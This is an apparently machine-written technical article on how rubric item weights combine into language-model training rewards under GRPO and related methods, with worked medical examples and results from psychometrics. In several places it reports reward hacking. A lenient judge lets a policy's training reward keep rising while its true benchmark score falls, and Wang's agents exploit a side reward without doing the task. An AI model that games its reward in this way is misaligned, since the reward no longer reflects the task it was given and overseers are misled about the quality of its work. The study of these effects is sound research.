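# Weighting schemes for combining rubric items into a training reward

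## How a rubric becomes a single reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and making the better-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can score an attempt by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. No such program exists for medical advice or scientific explanation, where a good answer has to be correct, complete, safe and readable. A rubric makes it possible to score such answers by breaking quality into separate requirements. A second language model marks the answer on each requirement, and a formula combines the marks into one number. The formula depends on how much each requirement counts, and researchers have decided this in very different ways.

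The policy is the model under training. A rubric item, which many papers call a "criterion", is one requirement in the rubric. The judge is the model that marks the policy's answers. Its mark for one item on one answer is a verdict, usually 1 if the item's description is true of the answer and 0 otherwise. An item's weight is the number that multiplies its verdict. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric reward as the sum of each item's weight times its verdict.

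### Items, judges and verdicts

Many studies of rubric rewards use HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. Physicians wrote the items for each conversation and gave every item between −10 and +10 points. In one conversation, which *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints, a user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone and the user wants to fix the posture. Three of the items, in paraphrase:

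- +9: tells the user how to relieve the neck strain and improve posture.
- +6: suggests less texting and more calls.
- −5: fails to advise professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse, or if numbness develops.

The third is a penalty item. It describes a fault, so a verdict of 1 costs the answer five points.

Training programs often query the judge once per item. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), each query returns a yes-or-no field and a short justification. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, ask for a one-sentence reason before the verdict. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, allow partial credit, so the judge can award any part of an item's weight. They also show the judge a source passage that the policy is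 not given.

When a judge misgrades a rubric item, the item's weight scales the error in the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on about 92% of verdicts in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper judge, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors gave undeserved credit. In science, it wrongly credited an item in about 20% of verdicts and wrongly refused credit in about 4%.

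### The normalised weighted sum

The training algorithm has no place for a list of verdicts. It takes one number per answer, which is why Tyagi and colleagues call reward design with rubrics an aggregation problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separates the two decisions involved: the items fix what the judge checks, and the aggregation fixes how the verdicts combine. The most common aggregation is a weighted average, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write as

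r = sum(w_j c_j) / sum(w_j)

where c_j is the verdict on item j, w_j is its weight, and both sums run over all items in the rubric for that prompt. With positive weights the result lies between 0 and 1, so a prompt with seven items and a prompt with twenty produce rewards on the same scale. Ordinary answer-checking is the special case of a single item with weight 1.

Tyagi and colleagues reproduce a HealthBench conversation in which the user takes cough syrup every morning, has an energy drink every day and feels jittery. One rubric item gives 7 points for recommending that the user check the syrup's ingredients, another gives 9 for suggesting a change in caffeine intake, and a third gives 9 for recommending medical evaluation in cases such as severe anxiety or panic. The printed answer meets the first two items but not the third, so its reward over these three items is (7 + 9) / 25 = 0.64.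 An answer that met the first and third items but not the second would also get 0.64, and the training algorithm would treat the two answers alike.

A weighted sum also lets credit on some items compensate for failure on others. In the neck-pain case, an answer that covers posture and texting but omits the warning signs scores 9 + 6 − 5 = 10 points. A more careful answer that covers posture and the warning signs but omits the texting advice scores only 9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats this property as the main weakness of rubric rewards.

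Averaging reduces the effect of random judge error. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors on different items are independent and each has variance τ², the error in the reward has variance τ² × sum(w_j²) / (sum(w_j))². With ten equally weighted items, the variance is a tenth of τ². If one of the ten holds half the total weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is about 0.28 of τ², roughly the same as with three or four equally weighted items. Concentrating weight on the most important item therefore makes the reward depend more on a single verdict. Errors in the same direction across items, such as those from GPT-4o-mini's lenient grading, do not average out under any weights.

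A judge can instead read the whole rubric at once and return one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses the score as the policy's reward.

### Two ways to write a fault

Penalty items break the formula above. In the neck-pain rubric the three weights add up to 10, while a perfect answer earns 15 points, for a reward of 1.5. HealthBench avoids this by dividing by the positive weights only:

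r = sum(w_j c_j over all items) / sum(w_j over positive items)

A perfect answer now gets 15/15 = 1. An answer that meets neither positive item and commits the fault gets −5/15, or about −0.33.

The alternative is to reword the item so that it rewards avoiding the fault. The third item becomes "advises professional help if symptoms worsen", with a weight of +5, and the ordinary formula applies again. Gunjal and colleagues describe their pitfall items this way, for example "The response avoids misinformation". Mahmoud and colleagues get the same result without rewording negative items, by taking the absolute value of the weight and replacing c_j with 1 − c_j.

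These two forms normalise differently. Write P for the total of the positive weights and N for the total size of the negative ones. The penalty form divides by P and the "avoids" form by P + N, and for any one answer

r_avoids = (P × r_penalty + N) / (P + N)

With P = 15 and N = 5, an answer that gives only posture advice scores 4/15 = 0.27 in the penalty form and 9/20 = 0.45 in the flipped form. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same HealthBench answers both ways. The untrained model got 0.212 in the original penalty form and 0.474 in the flipped form, and the final trained model got 0.308 and 0.539. Switching to the flipped form therefore more than doubled the starting score and reduced the apparent gain from training from about 0.10 to about 0.07.

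An item's weight must be negative if the item describes a fault and positive if it describes a virtue. The example rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* give a weight of −1 to both a medical item that begins "Does not mention the risks", which is a fault, and a chemistry item that says the answer must not make a certain false assumption, which is a virtue. A literal sum would deduct a point from an answer that meets the chemistry item. Gunjal and colleagues instead trained with a positive weight on pitfalls, which suits the chemistry item but, read literally, would reward the omission in the medical one.

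Accounts of HealthBench scoring also differ on how to handle negative scores. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each answer's score to the range from 0 to 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets individual scores go below zero and clips only the average over all conversations. If each answer's score is clipped before it is used as a training reward, two bad answers can both receive exactly 0 even when one is worse than the other.

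### From rewards to learning: GRPO

Most of this work trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method it replaced, PPO, trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of several answers to the same prompt as the yardstick. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to one prompt. These form the rollout group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, Gunjal and colleagues 16.
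2. The judge marks every answer, and the aggregation formula gives each answer one reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. (Bhattarai and colleagues subtract the mean of the *other* answers, which enlarges all the differences by the same factor.)
4. It divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. It adjusts the policy so that, as *COPO* (2025) describes, answers above the group average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model often restrain the change.

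If all rewards in the group are equal, their standard deviation is zero. Tyagi and colleagues then set every advantage to zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt in that round.

Suppose the rubric contains only the three items above, and the policy gives four answers to the neck-pain question. The verdicts for each answer appear in the order +9, +6, −5.

| Answer covers | Verdicts | Penalty form | "Avoids" form | Advantage (both forms) | Advantage if negative scores become 0 |
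|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture, texting, warning signs | 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.26 | +1.43 |
| Posture, warning signs | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.44 | +0.36 |
| Posture only | 1, 0, 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | −0.24 | −0.53 |
| None of these | 0, 0, 1 | −0.33 | 0.00 | −1.47 | −1.25 |

The two ways of writing the fault give identical advantages. For a single prompt, one reward is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, and step 3 removes the shift while step 4 removes the stretch. For the same reason, the denominator of the weighted sum has no effect on the advantages within a prompt, and Tyagi and colleagues define their standard baseline reward as a plain sum without one. The denominator does affect averages over many prompts, and it affects training that skips step 4. Without that step, the penalty form in this example would produce advantages a third larger than the "avoids" form.

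Clipping is different because it changes only some answers' rewards. Raising the worst answer's reward from −0.33 to 0 lifts the group mean, and training then pushes the posture-only answer down more than twice as hard, even though that answer's verdicts and reward are unchanged.

That answer also shows that a single reward doesn't distinguish an answer's good parts from its bad ones. Its posture advice is sound and met the item worth the most in the rubric, but the answer's total is below average, so the update makes all of its text less likely, including that advice.

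### Where the weights come from

Nothing so far determines what the weights should be. The main sources are these:

- Nobody chooses them, and every item counts equally, which *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) calls the common practice and tries to improve on by having a language model compare items in pairs for importance.
- A label such as "essential" or "optional" stands for a fixed number, as in one of the methods of Gunjal and colleagues.
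- An expert gives each item points, as the HealthBench physicians did.
- The item has a place in a tree of requirements, and the reward is a weighted total of the verdicts at the leaves, as in *RubricsTree* (2026).
- A search finds the weights that best reproduce a known ranking of answers, as *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) does with past attempts by coding agents.
- Statistics of the items and verdicts set them, for example the correlations between items in RRD, a method that Shan and Shao list in their survey.
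- The state of training changes them as it goes along, as in *MetaRubric* (2026), which moves weight towards the kinds of item the policy currently fails.

### Grading weights and training weights

A model can be trained with one set of rubric weights and graded with another. Gunjal and colleagues trained medical policies with label-based weights, then graded them on HealthBench using the points physicians assigned. Tyagi and colleagues changed the training weights from one epoch to the next, but on their own image-based dataset they graded the models from every reward scheme with the same weighted sum, using fixed human weights.

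A grading weight reflects how much a requirement matters in the answer a user finally reads. A training weight is used to change the policy, so a good value depends partly on what the policy can already do. For example, a medical warning may deserve nine points in the grade, but giving it nine points in the training reward is a poor choice if the policy already includes the warning every time.

Training rewards are therefore a bad basis for comparing weighting schemes. Each scheme has its own scale, and a policy can raise its training reward without getting better. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the latter happen when they kept the weights fixed and varied only the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising, but the policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.29 after 200 steps and fell to 0.28 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score at step 450 was 0.32.

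## How an item's weight becomes pressure on the policy

A weight reaches the policy only through the advantage, so the effect of a weight becomes visible when the advantage is written out item by item. Let c_ij be the verdict on item j for answer i, and let p_j be the item's pass rate, the fraction of answers in the rollout group that meet it. The reward of answer i is

r_i = sum_j w_j c_ij / W

where W is the sum of the weights. Averaging over the group turns each verdict into a pass rate, so the mean reward is sum_j w_j p_j / W. Subtracting this mean and dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, gives

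advantage_i = sum_j w_j (c_ij − p_j) / (W σ)

*CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for a reward whose weights change from one group to the next. The weights stay fixed within each group, so the formula holds for any weighted sum. *CompoWorld* also adds a tiny constant to σ to prevent division by zero. A penalty item fits the same formula with a negative w_j, and W then includes only the positive weights.

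An answer that meets item j gains w_j (1 − p_j) in the numerator, and an answer that fails it loses w_j p_j. The difference between the two is always w_j, but the pass rate p_j determines how much of it is gain and how much is loss. Suppose 15 of 16 answers meet a 10-point item. Each of the 15 gains about 0.6 and the one that fails loses about 9.4, so the item works as a penalty on that answer. If only one of the 16 meets the item, it gains about 9.4 and the others each lose about 0.6, so the item works as a bonus for that answer.

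### Saturated and dead items

If every answer meets an item, c_ij and p_j are both 1, and if no answer does, both are 0. In either case the item's term is zero, whatever its weight. Tyagi and colleagues found that roughly half of all rubric items were in one of these two states before training.

The weight on a saturated item still has a use, unlike the weight on a dead item. If the policy later starts to drop the saturated item's behaviour, the item becomes active again, and the few answers that fail it receive almost all of the penalty. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* that reweighting cannot introduce a behaviour that none of the sampled answers contains, so their method changes the sampling. When the policy rarely or never shows a capability, they steer half of the training answers with a description of it, then train on those answers as replies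 to the original question.

Between these extremes, an item's pull varies smoothly with its pass rate. Write z_i for the change in the policy's parameters that would make answer i more likely. *CompoWorld* shows that, at the start of an update, item j contributes its weight times the group average of (c_ij − p_j) z_i. For 0-or-1 verdicts, that average equals

p_j (1 − p_j) × (average z of answers that meet the item − average z of answers that fail it)

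The factor p_j (1 − p_j) is the variance of the verdicts on item j. It peaks at 0.25 when half the answers meet the item and falls to zero when all or none do. In a group of 16 answers, a 10-point item that 15 answers meet therefore has a coefficient of 10 × 0.059 = 0.59, while a 3-point item that 8 answers meet has a larger one, 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. An item's effect on the policy also depends on how different the passing and failing answers are.

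### A worked example: four answers about a medicine

Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take, and the policy writes four answers. Answer A gives the correct dose and little else. B explains how to calculate the dose but gets the arithmetic wrong and recommends an overdose. C gives the dose, the calculation and the signs that call for urgent care. D is long and well organised but never states the dose.

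| Item | A | B | C | D | Equal weight | Tier weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct dose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2. When to seek urgent care | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 6 |
| 3. How the dose is calculated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 4. Storage advice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 5. Clear headings | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 6. Avoids an overdose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −8 for an overdose |

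The tier weights stand for importance labels. The points follow the HealthBench form, so each answer's total is divided by the 27 positive points available. The next table gives each answer's reward, with its advantage in brackets.

| Scheme | A | B | C | D | Advantages of A and C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 (−1.34) | 0.50 (−0.45) | 0.67 (+0.45) | 0.83 (+1.34) | −0.89 |
| Tiers | 0.49 (−0.57) | 0.33 (−1.33) | 0.85 (+1.20) | 0.74 (+0.69) | +0.63 |
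| Points | 0.37 (−0.40) | 0.11 (−1.42) | 0.78 (+1.20) | 0.63 (+0.62) | +0.80 |

Only answers A and C state the correct dose. Under all three schemes, the update makes A less likely and C more likely, so the net effect on stating the dose depends on which change is larger. With equal weights, the push against A is three times the push towards C and the sum is −0.89, so training discourages the policy from stating the dose even though the rubric rewards it. With tiers or points, the sum is positive and training encourages the policy to state the dose.

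The low weight on the dose is only part of the reason. Among these four answers, the two with clear headings are exactly the two that omit the dose, and the same two give storage advice. Any credit for headings or storage therefore goes to answers without the dose. Covariance measures this kind of opposition. For two yes-or-no items it is the fraction of answers that meet both, minus the product of their pass rates. The dose has a covariance of 0.25 with itself, −0.25 with headings, −0.25 with storage, −0.125 with the calculation, 0 with urgent care and +0.125 with avoiding an overdose. Multiplying each covariance by the other item's weight and adding them up gives the direction of the push on the dose. The push is upward when

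w_1 + w_6/2 > w_4 + w_5 + w_3/2

where w_6 is the size of the overdose weight. Equal weights give 1.5 against 2.5, so the push is downward. Tiers give 1.45 against 0.95, and points give 14 against 8.5.

The opposition here is due to chance in a sample of four answers. If D had also stated the correct dose, equal weights would have reinforced stating the dose too, because the advantages of the three answers that stated it would have summed to +0.51. When two items are unrelated in the policy's answers, their covariance averages out over many groups and leaves the item's own positive term. Opposition is more serious when it lasts. If the policy habitually leaves out the figure when it writes long, well-organised answers, every group pushes in the same direction.

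Adding advantages also only approximates the effect on the dose, because the version of GRPO that Tyagi and colleagues and *CompoWorld* use divides each answer's contribution by its length. If A were half as long as C, each of A's tokens would count twice as much as each of C's. The sum under tiers would fall from +0.63 to +0.06, and the sum under points from +0.80 to +0.40.

Adding a seventh item that all four answers meet, such as naming the medicine, changes the equal-weight rewards to 0.43, 0.57, 0.71 and 0.86 but leaves the advantages at −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Giving the new item 10 points in the third scheme raises A's reward from 0.37 to 0.54 and B's from 0.11 to 0.35, and again leaves every advantage unchanged.

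### Effective weight as a share of variance

An item's effective weight is its influence on the differences in reward between answers. One way to measure it starts from an identity that Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, use to analyse training with several rewards: the variance of a total equals the sum of the covariances between all pairs of its parts, including each part with itself. Collecting the terms that belong to item j gives its share of the reward variance,

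share_j = w_j Cov(c_j, r) / Var(r)

where r is the plain weighted sum, before the division by W. The shares add up to 100%. For an item with a positive weight, the share has the same sign as the net push on the behaviour, because the advantages of the answers that meet item j add up to the group size times Cov(c_j, r) / σ.

For the medicine example, each cell in the table below gives the item's share of the total weight, then its share of the variance. The weight shares under points count the overdose deduction as 8.

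| Item | Equal | Tiers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 17%, −20% | 26%, 20% | 29%, 29% |
| Urgent care | 17%, 40% | 18%, 42% | 17%, 40% |
| Calculation | 17%, 30% | 18%, 13% | 14%, 7% |
| Storage | 17%, 20% | 8%, −6% | 9%, −9% |
| Headings | 17%, 20% | 8%, −6% | 9%, −9% |
| Avoids an overdose | 17%, 10% | 23%, 38% | 23%, 41% |

Under equal weights, the dose item has a sixth of the weight but a negative share of the variance, which means that answers meeting it scored lower overall than answers failing it. The item therefore narrows the gaps between rewards. The urgent care item accounts for about 40% of the variance in every column, more than twice its share of the weight. The answers that mention urgent care, C and D, also do well on most of the other items.

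Overlapping items act as one heavier item. Storage and headings have identical verdicts here, so under equal weights they have the same effect as one item with weight 2. Replacing the pair with a single item of weight 1 gives A and B a reward of 0.40 and C and D a reward of 0.80. The advantages of A and C then cancel, and the push on the dose disappears. So a rubric writer who states one requirement as two items doubles its weight, even if the rubric lists equal weights.

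Requirements that depend on each other have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues train coding models with a weight of 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing all the tests. A program with a syntax error fails all four items, so in a group where some programs have syntax errors and the rest pass every test, the items behave as one item with weight 0.95.

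Overlap can also build up over a whole topic. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) sorts rubric items into broader dimensions of quality and argues that dimensions with many heavily weighted items dominate the GRPO signal, so a policy can raise its reward while neglecting dimensions with few items. It proposes standardising each dimension's score within the group, averaging the results with equal weight and standardising again, so that a dimension with ten items counts as much as a dimension with one.

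These calculations assume verdicts of 0 or 1. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with graded scores, an item's influence also depends on how far apart the judge scores answers that satisfy the item and answers that don't.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Multiplying every weight by 100 doesn't change the advantages, because W grows by the same factor. Without W, σ would grow by that factor and the advantages would still be the same. Only the ratios between weights matter, and within a group, only the ratios between the weights of items on which the answers get different verdicts. If the four medicine answers differed on a single item, with two meeting it and two failing, their advantages would be +1 and −1 whether the item's weight was 0.3 or 10. A minor item can therefore produce as large an update as a major one when the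 answers tie on every other item.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this effect on language-model agents doing simulated household tasks. The agents received a large reward for completing the task and a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward supplied most of the remaining variation in reward. Wang set the prediction reward's coefficient to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 in separate runs. All three runs collapsed, with final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. The largest advantages were about 7 to 9 in each run, with no trend across the tenfold range of coefficients. Removing only the division by σ brought performance back to that of agents trained without the prediction reward.

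The algebra also applies to rubrics, but the effect may be less severe. Wang's runs standardised rewards over up to 200 steps, which allows much larger advantages than standardising over a group of four answers. The coefficient also starts to matter again once another part of the reward varies by a similar amount. The experiment did not use a rubric and was reported in a single-author preprint.

Division by σ amplifies noise in the same way. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Suppose four answers are equally good and the judge wrongly credits one of them with one item. That answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58, however small the item's weight.

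Without dividing by σ, the advantage is sum_j w_j (c_ij − p_j) / W. In the medicine example, the advantages of A and C then add to −0.17 under equal weights, +0.13 under tiers and +0.20 under points. The signs are the same as before because σ is one positive number for the whole group. However, a prompt whose answers differ widely in reward now moves the policy more than one whose answers differ slightly.

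Dividing the reward by the total weight W gives saturated items an indirect effect. The 10-point item that all four answers meet raises W from 27 to 37, which shrinks every advantage on that prompt by 27%. A dead item, which no answer meets, has the same effect if it carries the same weight. A plain sum that isn't divided by W avoids this, but the size of the update then depends on the overall scale of the weights.

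Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) got a different result from Wang when they removed the division in *GDPO*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With standard GRPO, the model formatted its output correctly 76% of the time on the test benchmark. Without the division, it did so 0% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.3%.

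The same mechanism may explain both experiments. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, only the format reward varies. Dividing by σ scales that small difference up to the size of the differences in groups where correctness varies. Without the division, it stays smaller. The scaling helped Liu and colleagues because format was worth learning. In Wang's runs, it amplified a reward that the agents could maximise without doing the task.

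A third option is to keep a divisor but change what it measures. Hu and colleagues point out that a single large-scale reward can dominate σ. In their three-reward example, one reward's own variance makes up 91% of the total. They replace the covariances in the divisor with correlations, which do not depend on scale, and leave the numerator unchanged. The relative weights of the rewards stay the same, while the size of the update depends on how strongly the rewards move together. This raised average accuracy across four coding benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO, depending on model size.

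### Normalising each item separately

Liu and colleagues propose a larger change. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. They developed it for a few separate rewards such as correctness and length. Applied to rubric items, it gives

advantage_i = sum_j w_j (c_ij − p_j) / s_j

where s_j is the standard deviation of item j's verdicts, equal to the square root of p_j (1 − p_j). Items with s_j = 0 contribute nothing. A last step standardises the totals over the whole training batch, which keeps the size of the updates stable as the number of rewards grows.

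Their motivating case has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the advantages −0.71 and +0.71. GDPO gives the first group the same values but the second −1.41 and +1.41, since the better answer there won on both rewards. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation. The medicine figures use the population version, which changes all the advantages in a group by the same factor.)

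Dividing by s_j also changes the balance between items. It doubles an item's weight when half the answers meet the item, and multiplies it by about 4.1 when 15 of 16 do. In the earlier comparison, the 10-point item that nearly every answer met had a coefficient of 0.59, against 0.75 for the 3-point item. Under GDPO the coefficients are 2.4 and 1.5, so the heavier item has the larger one. However, a single wrong verdict on a nearly saturated item does more harm. If all 16 answers meet an item but the judge wrongly fails one, that answer loses 3.9 times the item's weight, compared with 0.94 times in the numerator of the ordinary formula.

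Separate normalisation can also give different advantages to answers with equal total rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning with several rewards, proves this and proves that GRPO always gives such answers the same advantage. Under separate normalisation, an answer that earns its points on items with pass rates close to 0 or 1 gets a higher advantage than one that earns the same number of points on items that about half the answers meet.

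Normalising each item separately does little to reduce opposition between items. In the medicine example, after the results are rescaled to the same spread as before, the advantages of A and C sum to −0.84 under equal weights, +0.60 under tiers and +0.78 under points. These sums are close to the GRPO figures because the method evens out how much each item varies but doesn't change the correlations between items.

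An example in the GDPO paper shows the limit. Three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives every answer zero advantage. With equal weights, GDPO does the same, because each answer's two standardised rewards are equal and opposite and cancel when added. The paper says GDPO's advantages would be non-zero here, which is wrong for equal weights.

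GDPO's training results are positive but uneven. Averaged over five runs of the tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues report 32.8% accuracy with GDPO against 30.2% with GRPO, and correct format in 80.7% of outputs against 76.3%. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before this training, so the benefit of GDPO was shorter answers at nearly the same accuracy.

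In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, GDPO's average accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's log of training runs, lists four failed variants and attributes the first failure to normalising five reward channels separately, which diluted the signal for correctness. This is weak evidence because the log gives only a brief diagnosis for each run and one of the four ran out of memory.

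Rubrics have many more items than these experiments had rewards, and many items barely vary within a group. Huang and colleagues do standardise individual rubric items, but they set the contribution of items they class as inactive to zero and do not redistribute the weight of those items to the rest. They then average the items within each capability and give every capability the same weight in the baseline advantage.

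Neither form of normalisation made training follow the assigned weights closely. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the weight on correctness fixed at 1 and the weight on the length limit at 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 shifted the share of over-length AIME answers by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the length weight was 0.25.

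Scale invariance explains part of this for GRPO. When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, only the length reward varies, and its weight cancels. GDPO applies the weight after standardising each reward, so the weight does not cancel in that way, yet GDPO was almost as insensitive to it. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the length limit is much easier to satisfy than the mathematics, so the policy satisfies it first at almost any weight. The weight had a more predictable effect when they gave credit for length only if the answer was also correct. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 then steadily increased the share of over-length answers under both methods.

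## Uniform averaging

The simplest scheme gives every item the same weight, so the reward is the fraction of the rubric's items that an answer meets:

r = sum(c_j) / K

where K is the number of items. Nobody has to justify any numbers. Equal weights also reduce random judge error as far as averaging can, because the error formula of Bhattarai and colleagues reaches its minimum when all weights are equal. But the scheme still sets priorities: a topic's importance depends on how many items the rubric happens to contain about it.

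Suppose a user asks whether to repair an old boiler or replace it. Under the rubric, the answer should compare the costs, mention a safety check, estimate the energy savings, suggest asking an installer, and use plain language. Each of these five items counts for 20% of the reward. Answer P compares the costs and uses plain language, so it scores 2/5 = 0.40. Answer Q mentions a safety check, estimates the energy savings, and uses plain language, so it scores 3/5 = 0.60.

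Now the rubric writer splits the cost item into three: the price of a repair, the price of a new boiler and how long each would last. P covers all three, so its score rises to 4/7 = 0.57, while Q's falls to 3/7 = 0.43. Costs now count for 43% of the reward, three times as much as any other requirement, although nobody decided that they were more important. If P and Q were the whole rollout group, the split would reverse the direction of the GRPO update.

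*Not All Criteria Matter* gives a similar example about longer hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative, but it makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping items, so uniform weighting scores it higher. Some methods estimate the overlap between items and correct for it, but uniform weighting does not.

### The case for equal weights

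Psychologists faced the same choice when they combined test scores and grades to predict how well someone would do. Wainer (1976) argued in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that equal weights lose very little accuracy even when the researcher knows the best weights exactly. For the argument to hold, every predictor must be scored so that a higher value predicts a better outcome, and the predictors should correlate positively with each other.

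The argument for uniform averaging is that accuracy falls slowly as a weight moves away from its best value. For uncorrelated predictors with variance 1, the share of the outcome's variance lost is the sum of the squared errors in the weights, so a weight that is off by 0.1 loses only 1%. Wainer let the true weights of k predictors fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, used 0.5 for all of them and put the expected loss below k/96. The figure should be k/48, because a uniform distribution of width 0.5 has a variance of 0.5²/12 = 1/48. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, cites a published correction and adds the more serious objection that the theorem's assumptions can hold for at most three predictors, because with four or more the assumed weights would explain over 100% of the variance in the outcome.

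The empirical case for uniform averaging is stronger than the theorem. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of predicting the same outcomes. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for each. The random weights all had the right sign, and the correlations for the regression weights come from cases not used to fit them.

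| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time. They also beat the regression weights in both student samples, but regression did better on the largest sample. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they outperform equal ones. He said the problem has a "flat maximum" because weights close to the best ones give almost the same predictions. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even when X and Y are unrelated.

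Rozeboom's own formula is easier to apply to a rubric. Let v be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Let α be Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that is 0 when the items are unrelated and approaches 1 when many items agree. For weights chosen at random, the squared correlation between the weighted total and the plain average is about

1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

A rubric of 30 items with weights spread evenly from 1 to 10 has v² = 0.27. If the items are unrelated, the weighted and unweighted scores correlate at about 0.89. If the average correlation between items is 0.2, α rises to 0.88 and the two scores correlate at about 0.98. When a rubric is long and its items broadly agree, even an expert's carefully chosen weights may barely change the ranking of the answers.

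However, rubric weights are not random, and Rozeboom stresses that the agreement can be much lower when the weights line up with a major division among the items. A rubric writer might well create this situation by weighting safety items above style items when the policy's safest answers are its least polished. In the earlier medicine example, where the correct dose was negatively correlated with headings and storage advice, the rewards under tiered and equal weights correlate at only 0.71. Rozeboom's formula gives 0.92 for the same weights on unrelated items of equal variance.

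Dawes also standardised the predictors before adding them and called equal weighting without this step "nonsensical" for variables on incomparable scales. Verdicts share a scale from 0 to 1, but their variances depend on the items' pass rates. Dawes's equal weighting is therefore closer to GDPO, which normalises each item separately, than to a plain average of verdicts.

### Items that pull against each other

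The case for equal weights fails when meeting one item makes another harder to meet, as with completeness and brevity. Suppose a rubric has four items about content and two about brevity: stay under 200 words, and leave out anything the user did not ask for. A short answer that meets two content items and both brevity items scores 4/6, and so does a long answer that meets all four content items and neither brevity item. If the rubric writer splits a content item that only the long answer meets into two, the long answer wins by 5/7 to 4/7. Splitting a brevity item instead makes the short answer win by the same margin.

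McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that attributes normally correlate negatively when somebody has to choose between options. An option that is best on every attribute wins under any positive weights, so weights matter only for options that are better in one respect and worse in another, and among those the attributes correlate negatively. He gave an example with two attributes whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the equal-weight score explains about 79% of the variance in the true score (a correlation of 0.89). If they correlate at −0.93, it explains only 12.4%.

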